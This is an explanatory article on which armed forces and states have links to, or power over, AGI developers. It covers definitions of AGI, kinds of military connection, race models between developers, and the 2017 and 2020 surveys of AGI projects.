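# Military ties and home countries of artificial general intelligence projects

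## What counts as an AGI project, a military connection and a national base

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least about as well as people. Dozens of companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the general-purpose models that might lead to AGI, and armed forces have become their customers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, all four gradually dropped those bans and sought defence partnerships, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine leading developers. Leading Chinese companies face American allegations of military ties.

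Governments therefore want to know which armed forces any such developer works with and which state has power over it. Both are hard to determine because "military ties" can mean a professor's research grant or software that helps choose targets, and a company can have its head office in one country, its owner in another and its computers in a third.

### AGI and the projects that pursue it

The term AGI has been linked to military use since at least 1997. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud's conference paper from that year on how new technologies might set off arms races, defined AGI as systems that match or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples included managing a mine or a factory, flying an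 aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. The definition did not require the machine to be conscious. Gubrud worried that AGI would remove the limits people place on war. People get tired, go home, make mistakes and sometimes refuse, which held back weapons development even during the Cold War. A state that could replace them would have an arms industry and a war machine that it could order into action "without delay or resistance".

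The phrase later spread from a second source, which had no military connection. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls hearing of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards.

Later definitions mostly leave them out too. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels, from a system with the abilities of an unskilled person to one that outperforms every skilled person. Others have set the threshold at $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult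 as the standard and scores AI systems on the kinds of cognitive tests psychologists give people, with 100% meaning AGI.

These definitions differ partly because they mix two properties, generality and level of intelligence. Musser distinguishes them in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" to mean something far beyond human ability. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps journal, treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Readers of both technical and military writing need to check which one an author means, because a warning about superintelligence is not a forecast about human-level software.

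Whether AGI already exists depends on how it is defined. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought so too. Neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. Two months later One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. The exact date matters little for military ties, because a government that fears a rival's AGI will worry about the organisation building it well before the work is finished.

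An AGI project, or developer, is an organisation or team that is trying to build AGI, whether or not it uses the word. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found many self-described AGI projects that showed no other sign of working on it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, probably draws too sharp a contrast between American companies that aim for AGI and a Chinese industry more concerned with practical applications. METR lists DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among those that have stated an intention to build AGI. A company that keeps training more capable general models is also doing much the same work as a declared AGI project, whatever it calls its goal.

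In late 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) behind them. China's list is longer and includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also called Zhipu), Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Europe's main developer is the French company Mistral. The Americans are ahead. In November the best public Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points on an index of many benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

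### Kinds of military connection

Gubrud expected the American military to pay for much of the research behind the technologies in the 1997 paper. For AGI, that mostly did not happen. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects in 2020, of which about half belonged to private corporations and none was a large government project. An outsider who looks for military AGI will therefore seldom find an army building it, and will instead find a link between an army and someone else's project.

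A military connection is any such link. There are at least seven kinds:

- The project is part of a military body, such as a defence ministry's own laboratory, and takes orders from it.
- The project receives research money from a military agency, as many university projects have from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research.
- The developer sells armed forces a product, which may be the same model that it sells to banks and hospitals.
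- Somebody adapts the model for military use. This may be the developer, a defence contractor or an army that has downloaded it.
- The project's scientists do joint research with military ones, and the two groups sign papers together.
- The project shares people with armed forces, for example a retired general on the board or an engineer who is also a reserve officer.
- The developer has a legal duty to assist, because a law in its home country lets officials demand its help, its data or its products.

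A table with one yes-or-no column for "military connection" would give all of these the same mark, even though some are very different. With a research grant, for example, a professor proposes to study something like how a program might imitate human memory, and a military agency pays for a few years of work. The results usually appear in journals, where foreign armies can also read them, and the agency may never use them. The agency doesn't run the project, but if it stopped paying, the project would shrink or need other funding.

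A contract for targeting software puts a finished product into operations in which people die. Officers build their routines around it and the company comes to depend on the revenue, while most of the details stay secret. Such a contract is evidence that a state has the capability now, whereas a grant is evidence that a military agency found a line of research interesting, perhaps years before any use.

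Even a contract like that does not show who controls whom. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A supplier may also not know how the military uses its product. AI-assisted targeting was prominent in the American campaign against Iran, and interviewers asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use stayed within the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

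Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai both reject the American allegations against them, but a denial cannot be assessed without knowing which kind of connection is in dispute. A company that says it has no military ties may mean that it sells nothing to an army, while its accuser may be referring to joint papers or shared staff, in which case both statements could be accurate.

### Dual use and open-weight models

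One reason to study military connections is that AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, so the technology itself reveals little about its intended use. METR gives an example from biology, where abilities that speed up medical research could also help someone design a weapon. In software security, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers in 2026, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. A list of such flaws would help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

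Nuclear inspectors can usually tell reactor fuel from bomb material by how far the uranium has been enriched. A general model has no equivalent mark, because it is designed for many uses. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) tries to refine the idea of dual use by borrowing a distinction from international relations between the "high" politics of security and survival and the "low" politics of economic and social affairs. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a bad fit for AGI and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Any such separation would have to rest on rules about customers and uses, so someone would have to know who the customers are.

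Open-weight models make that harder. Their developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run the model without the developer's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found misuse of these models especially hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. American frontier developers mostly keep their parameters private, while China is a major source of open-weight models, as Gul notes.

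What evidence of military use can prove depends on whether the model is private or open-weight. An army that wants to use a private model normally has to sign a contract with the developer or a reseller, but it can simply download an open-weight model. A document showing a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, running a DeepSeek model would therefore link the PLA to the model, but it would not establish that DeepSeek had agreed to anything or knew about the use. The same goes for any foreign army that downloads the same files.

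### National base

A project's national base is the country or countries whose governments have practical power over it. Five facts help determine the base, and each gives a government a different kind of power over the project.

Officials can most easily reach a project's managers at its headquarters, whether to give an order, carry out an inspection or make an arrest. The place of incorporation determines which company law applies, though it may be an island where the firm has only a registered address. Owners can replace the managers and are subject to their own governments. Staff have the know-how, and they need visas and permission to travel. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models, can be inspected or cut off by the state where it is located, and it often depends on export licences from another state.

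A project's headquarters, owner and data centres can be in different countries. DeepMind was based in London when Fitzgerald and colleagues surveyed the field, but it belonged to Google, an American company. Chinese developers have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu had to delay its releases when the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026. Zhipu has its headquarters in China, but its timetable depended partly on data centres in third countries and on a US government decision, and a definition based on practical power has to count that dependence. The US government has less power over Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

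A government can use the law to control a company based in its country without owning it. Anthropic, a private company, released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the model's suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security.

Which of the five facts matters most depends on what a government wants to do. To stop a project outright, it would probably want the headquarters within its reach. To slow one down, it may need only control over chips. If it fears that secrets will leak abroad, the staff matter more than the headquarters or the chips. Labeling a project with a single country is convenient, and fair for most of the large developers, but it hides these differences.

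### What outsiders can see

Nearly everything outsiders know about these matters comes from open sources, meaning information that anyone may lawfully obtain, such as scientific papers, published contracts, company records, court files and commercial satellite images. (The term comes from intelligence work and is unrelated to open-source software.) These sources show what organisations disclose, which may differ from what they do. For example, most of the companies in Fitzgerald and colleagues' survey did not list profit among their goals, though many presumably had it. Companies may well be even more reluctant to disclose work on weapons.

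Some activity leaves hardly any public trace. A contract or announcement may show that a model has been installed on a classified network, a government computer system for secret information, but outsiders cannot see what officers then ask it to do.

Much policy already depends on facts of this kind. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because otherwise "CCP-associated projects", those with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, would overtake them. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, but nobody had a clear answer. The argument depends on that answer and on what "associated" covers, which is no clearer.

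Three questions remain. Why should a project's military connections and national base change what anyone expects of it, or how its rivals behave? How can outsiders establish those facts, and how reliable are their findings? What do those facts imply for competition between states and for verification, which is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it?

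## Models and expert opinion on why military ties matter

In 1997 Gubrud feared that AGI would give a state an arms industry that would carry out any order. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, worried more about how fast such systems might transform technology. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) addressed the common objection that competition between countries would defeat any attempt to regulate these systems, much as it had frustrated efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The paper explained how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons.

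### The prospect of military dominance

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that AGI could disturb the balance between leading militaries more than armed drones do. A country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. With AGI, they had in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. A state might run a crash programme to get sole access to such systems for a few months or years, and use them to multiply its rate of technical progress. A rival only months behind could then find itself many generations of technology behind. A lead of many generations might let a country safely disarm a nuclear power, though a lead of one generation probably would not.

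Countries have held leads of that length before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union came second so soon partly because its spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

A government that believed this argument might hurry because it wanted the power for itself or because it did not trust a rival with it. Even a country with purely defensive aims would race out of distrust alone, and its haste would alarm the others. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Shulman and Armstrong also expected governments to want control over any system that could start an intelligence explosion. A rival would therefore probably see a developer's military ties as a worrying sign that the state was taking control of the technology.

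Racing to build advanced AI also raises the risk of an accident. An accident would threaten everyone, but the benefits of finishing first would go mostly to the winner, so each competitor has reason to take more risk than the competitors would collectively want. Shulman and Armstrong thought the powers most optimistic or careless about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

Much of this depends on whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power, which is disputed. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists reasons for doubt. States can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and a plan to jam every launcher at once with tiny drones would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a first strike would fail today, since no country can find all of another's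 submarines and mobile missiles. But it suggests that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, letting a country with a lead in AI build up very quickly. The doubters seem to have the stronger argument about early AGI, because an attacker has to get nearly everything right, but their argument is weaker against a rival that has had years to build.

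A state may act on the belief that AGI will bring military dominance even if that belief is wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides could each think they would win a war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reason for racing also makes racing dangerous, because if superintelligence promises a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to risk a war to prevent it. Later proposals for deterrence by sabotage draw on the same idea. Experts in a Perry World House collection disagreed about whether the greater danger was the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

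### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the trade-off between speed and safety.

1. Each team has a capability, *c*, for building AI. A random draw between 0 and a maximum, μ, sets its value.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins and builds the first AI.
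4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

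When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its chance of ending up with its own working AI is then at most *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e* to the laggard. The laggard therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader as long as *s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without inviting a challenge, so it sets its safety at *D*/*e*, or at 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this same formula.

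Suppose the lead is 0.2. With enmity at 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it gains nothing by doing so, because standing aside is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With enmity at 0.8, the leader's safety falls to 0.25, the chance of disaster rises to 75%, and both of the laggard's options are worth only 0.05.

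The same team wins in both cases, and the trailing team never builds anything. All of the added danger comes from the precautions the leader skips to stay ahead. That danger depends only on the ratio of the lead, *D*, to the enmity, *e*, so doubling the enmity does the same harm as halving the lead. The leader takes full precautions only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

More teams raise the risk, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the paper's formula gives an average risk of 42% for two teams and 67% for five. These percentages show which way the risk moves, but they are not forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure an enmity of 0.4 or a lead of 0.2.

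### What military ties and home countries might change

The model does not include the teams' customers or headquarters. Armstrong and colleagues mention nations only when they suggest that building trust between nations and groups could reduce enmity. Any link between the model's variables and military ties is therefore an interpretation, and Armstrong and colleagues did not make the one in this table.

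| Variable | Possible effect of a military tie | Possible effect of different home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity (*e*) | Rises if rivals expect an army to use the winner's AI against them | Rises between adversaries, but perhaps not between allies |
| Lead (*D*) | Grows if the army funds the leader, shrinks if it funds the laggard | Changes if one state cuts off another's chips or staff |
| Number of teams | Falls if a government merges projects | Rises if every state wants its own |
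| Knowledge of rivals | Falls as work moves onto classified networks | Falls if scientists stop sharing results across borders |

The most plausible effect of military ties is on enmity between projects. A country might lose its independence to an adversary's army, which is worse than a company losing sales to a commercial competitor. The kind of tie should matter a good deal, since hardly anyone would be alarmed by a university grant for memory research, but a contract for targeting software might cause alarm.

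A single tie can also push the risk in both directions. Suppose a defence contract gives the leader more money and widens its lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but also doubles the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level drops from 0.5 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 62.5%. The contract would have to double the lead to 0.4 to keep the risk at 50%.

### Whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous

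In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities of up to 2, their formulas put the risk at zero when neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. This complicates a common reason to distrust secret military research, which is that a government that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst.

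A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, but a weak team can win only if the other is also weak, which is unlikely. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often. This makes public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge, but the order can change. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are at most 0.5, taking risks counts for more than skill, and the chance of disaster is 78% with private knowledge, 67% with public knowledge, and 50% when neither team knows even its own capability.

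Total ignorance no longer describes the situation of AGI developers. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it described the field fairly well, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers now publish benchmark scores for the models they release but keep their newest models private. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents this gap as a delay before rivals see a developer's progress.

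Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins by adding luck. A variable called decisiveness measures how much a small lead improves a state's chances. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model reduces to the *D*/*e* rule, so the worked example is a special case of it. When small leads nearly settle the race, public information is more dangerous than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues had found for high enmity. When luck plays a larger part, public information is safer, because states that see they are far apart compete less and those that are close gain less from cutting corners.

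Emery-Xu and colleagues tested this against history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Secrecy intensified that race. But the launch of Sputnik started another race by showing everyone how close the two countries were in space technology, and South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals to do the same. These four or so cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they can't confirm it, but they do show that openness doesn't always calm a race.

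Other arguments against secrecy are stronger than the one about worst-case fears. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust, which makes agreements harder to reach. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. All of these results concern knowledge of how *capable* a rival is, whereas news of a defence contract is mostly about what a developer's AI is for. The teams in the 2013 and 2023 models already know how hostile they are to each other, so those models cannot show whether publishing such contracts would calm a rival or frighten it.

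### How well the model's assumptions hold

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster is equally bad for everyone. That assumption fits a runaway superintelligence better than a faulty product, where the careless developer would bear much of the harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls on the developer who cuts corners, and reports that spreading the harm more widely did not change its main results.

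Two later models assume a shared catastrophe and reach opposite conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a country suffers the same catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it. The size of the catastrophe therefore cancels out when the country compares moving first with being beaten, and both sides race as if the risk did not exist. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model separates the harm of losing control of the AI from the harm of losing to the other country. If losing control is much worse, a selfish government can prefer the pause. In the 2013 model's terms, that government has an enmity well below 1. Which conclusion holds probably depends on whether each country thinks its restraint would change what the other does.

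In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each team also chooses only once and cannot react to the others. A tie is the worst case, because a lead of zero means no precautions. Real competitors watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that respond to each other over time, and in that model rivals who are level may both pause.

A bigger lead may not always help either. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wide gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back a risky technology until it has caught up. If that is right, a desperate laggard matters more than the 2013 model allows, because the laggard in that model only ever threatens to act.

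Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of losing out at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants played no more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

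In a further, unplanned analysis of 338 participants, people were much more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but despite the paper's title, the evidence for this is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Risky choices in the game endangered only the player who made them, so we can learn little from the experiment about a danger that everyone shares. If governments behave at all like these players, seeing a rival cut corners would influence them more than an expert's estimate of the danger.

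All of these models assume that somebody is racing to build AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among the assumptions behind the case for racing, along with the belief that powerful AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. If China is not trying to build AGI quickly, the United States has no urgent need to do so. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and the project surveys of 2017 and 2020 also suggest that a race may be avoidable.

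### What AGI researchers thought in 2009

The models do not settle whether an AGI built by a military would itself be more dangerous than one built by somebody else. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports one of the few surveys to have asked specialists. Co-author Ben Goertzel popularised the term AGI. The survey questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers held in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others led or did research at independent organisations and technology companies, and one was a patent lawyer. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

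Most of the questions were about timing, but one set concerned the first AGI able to pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human. Participants estimated the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity if the builder were an open-source project, the United States military, or a private for-profit company.

The experts' answers differed widely. In their magazine summary, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report that four experts put the probability above 60% whoever the builder was. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders. The rest thought that the builder mattered but disagreed about which one was the most dangerous. Part of the disagreement was over the source of the danger, with several experts more worried about the AGI itself and others about the people who would control it. Experts in the second group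 have a clear reason to care whether those people are military officers or company executives.

The study therefore gives some support to the view that a project's sponsor matters, but not to the view that specialists consider the military the worst sponsor. Neither the magazine summary nor AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, which describes the study's charts and methods, gives an average for each builder, though an average from 21 people would not mean much. AI Impacts also says that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive. The only military the study covered was the American one, so it doesn't show what these experts would have thought of the Chinese military.

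Most of its participants also doubted that massive funding would speed up AGI by much, a view that now looks mistaken. Several preferred modest grants for many groups to a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. If they had been right, military funding would give a developer hardly any lead. Since then, however, progress has come largely from ever greater amounts of data and computing power, as Rendall and colleagues describe, and a state can pay for both.

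### The case for military involvement

The argument for military involvement starts with security. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and armed forces have long experience of vetting staff, guarding buildings and catching spies. They also have a clear chain of responsibility and good reason to want equipment that behaves as expected, since an unpredictable weapon endangers its own side. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a 2018 workshop, suggests studying whether governments could turn a race in capabilities into a race in "security, predictability and control", aims that many officers would share.

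Supporters can also argue that the military in a democracy is more accountable to the public than a company is. Generals answer to elected ministers and depend on a legislature for their budget, while a company's managers answer to its owners. Private developers have not been obviously more careful, either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recounts that several safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories, including OpenAI, in 2024 over concerns that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

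Governments may eventually take over AGI projects whatever anyone prefers. An essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk cites the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as evidence that the American state is good at technical breakthroughs when it tries. It also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected governments to outspend any private company once they took superhuman AI seriously. If so, early government involvement with proper safeguards could be better than a hurried takeover later.

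The history of military science supports only part of this. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was one of the most closely guarded programmes ever. A disciplined organisation that reliably carries out orders will also carry out reckless ones. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller feared that it might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. The test went ahead after informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely. The formal study came after the test, too late to protect anybody, as Shulman and Armstrong point out. They conclude that the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a catastrophe, because the leaders believed that the risk was tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the United States spent less on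 safety relative to performance as the bomb came to look achievable.

The claim about accountability is the weakest of the three. Voters and most legislators cannot judge a programme they are not allowed to know about. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in closed cities left off most maps, and an anthrax leak from the programme at Sverdlovsk killed scores of people. Democracies have better safeguards, but they also keep military secrets, and AGI might weaken those safeguards. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race to superintelligence could undermine liberal democracy, and Shulman and Armstrong warn that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could make totalitarian rule permanent.

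A military takeover could still reduce the danger if it ended the competition between companies at home, which is part of the appeal of a single government project. The 2013 model can be used to estimate the effect roughly. With five developers, enmity at 0.5, and publicly known capabilities ranging up to 2, the average risk of disaster is 45%. Merging the developers into two national projects would cut the risk to 23% if enmity stayed the same, but only to 42% if the projects belonged to rival armies and enmity doubled to 1.

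## The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger of a race depends on how many teams there are, how close together they are and how hostile they are to each other. Applying such a model requires a list of real projects. Earlier surveys had compared technical designs. Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), a working paper from the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was the first to record who ran each project, where it was, and whether it had links to armed forces. Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues, including Baum, repeated the survey and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

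No third edition seems to have appeared, and the counts are out of date, since they predate several of the companies that lead the field in 2026. The surveys' classification rules still matter because anyone who classifies a developer from open sources has to make the same decisions, such as how weak a link to the military can be and still count.

### How the researchers found projects

Baum looked for AGI projects in eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of papers from the AGI conference, 11 technical surveys and two online lists, and ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. Fitzgerald and colleagues updated the survey, mostly between June and September 2020. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and took suggestions from readers of the first survey.

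The 2020 survey counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity since the start of 2018, such as a paper or an updated website. Its 72 active projects therefore include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had recently shut down.

Better searching explains most of the apparent growth. Of the 39 projects that were not in the 2017 survey, 26 were found through Crunchbase, GitHub or a reader. Fitzgerald and colleagues also recounted the projects active in 2017 and found at least 70, so the first survey had missed 25 of them, more than a third. Nearly all of the missed projects were tiny, and only one was in a size class above about 15 full-time staff.

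| | Projects in the 2017 survey | All known 2017 projects | 2020 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Military connection: yes | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Military connection: no | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Military connection: unspecified | 33 | 58 | 61 |

All three columns use the 2020 rules, so they are comparable. The wider search found dozens of extra projects, most of them at private companies, but no extra military connections. Small start-ups may have few such ties, or the researchers' method may have been bad at finding them.

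### The rule for military connections

Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for military connections by searching for keywords on project websites and the wider internet, and by reading the acknowledgements in recent papers, where scientists thank their funders. They then gave each project one of three labels:

- "Yes" if it was part of a military organisation, received military money or worked with armed forces in any other way. Any link counted, however small, even if it had nothing to do with AGI.
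- "No" if it stated that it did not work with armed forces.
- "Unspecified" in every other case.

In the 2020 survey, a single grant was enough for a "yes", but the researchers could not label a project "no" just because they had found no military ties. For example, they found no sign of US defence contracts for Facebook and still labelled its project "unspecified". The 2017 survey had allowed a "no" when a project was small enough to check completely. Fitzgerald and colleagues dropped that option because checking a whole project was too difficult, so two Swedish projects moved from "no" to "unspecified".

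The stricter rule is better, but it allows very few conclusions. Nine projects had a military connection, two had none, and the other 61 (85%) were "unspecified", so the true number with military connections could be anywhere from 9 to 70. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2017 survey states that "few projects have military connections", but the data support only the claim that the researchers found few.

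Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that many of the 61 probably had no military connection, since they did no military work and were not at the kind of institution that usually has military ties. This is reasonable for a hobbyist's GitHub project but much less convincing for the research arms of large technology companies. Google had extensive US defence contracts in 2020, but they appeared unrelated to DeepMind, so the survey classed DeepMind as "unspecified". It classed Microsoft's AI research group the same way because the group's link to the company's military programme was unclear. It also classed Uber's AI lab as "unspecified" because Uber was working with the US Army Research Laboratory on flying taxis, but apparently not through the lab.

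The rule thus counted a broad range of military links, but only if the AGI project itself had them. Excluding a parent company's contracts makes sense for judging what the project's own staff are doing. But those contracts matter a great deal for judging whether an army could get the technology, because the parent decides what to sell.

The two "no" labels rest on different evidence. The leader of AERA, an Icelandic project, had criticised military AI in a published ethics policy. The Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain, had funding from a European Union programme that pays only for civilian work. Armies could still use what either project publishes, and the Human Brain Project itself had expressed concern about military use of open-source code. Of the 72 projects, 33 had put at least some of their code online for anyone to download.

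Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that another team applying these rules might have produced a somewhat different list. They changed 46 entries from the 2017 survey, fewer than half of them because the project itself had changed. The rest of the changes came from new rules or corrected mistakes.

### The nine projects with military connections

None of the nine projects was large. The survey defines "small" as up to about 5 full-time staff, "small-medium" as 5 to 15, and "medium" as 15 to 30, with some allowance for funding and publications.

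| Project | Home | Military connection | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | Carnegie Mellon University | US Navy research funding; military laboratories among its listed collaborators | Medium |
| CLARION | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | US Navy and Army research funding | Small-medium |
| Leabra | University of California, Davis | US Navy and Army research funding | Small-medium |
| LIDA | University of Memphis | US Navy funded and used an earlier program | Medium |
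| Sigma | University of Southern California | US Army, Navy and Air Force research funding | Small-medium |
| Soar | University of Michigan and SoarTech | Customers include US military research laboratories and DARPA | Medium |
| Cyc | Cycorp, a company in Texas | $25 million contract to analyse terrorism | Medium |
| China Brain Project | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Partnership with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences | Small |
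| Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Paper written with the same military academy | Medium |

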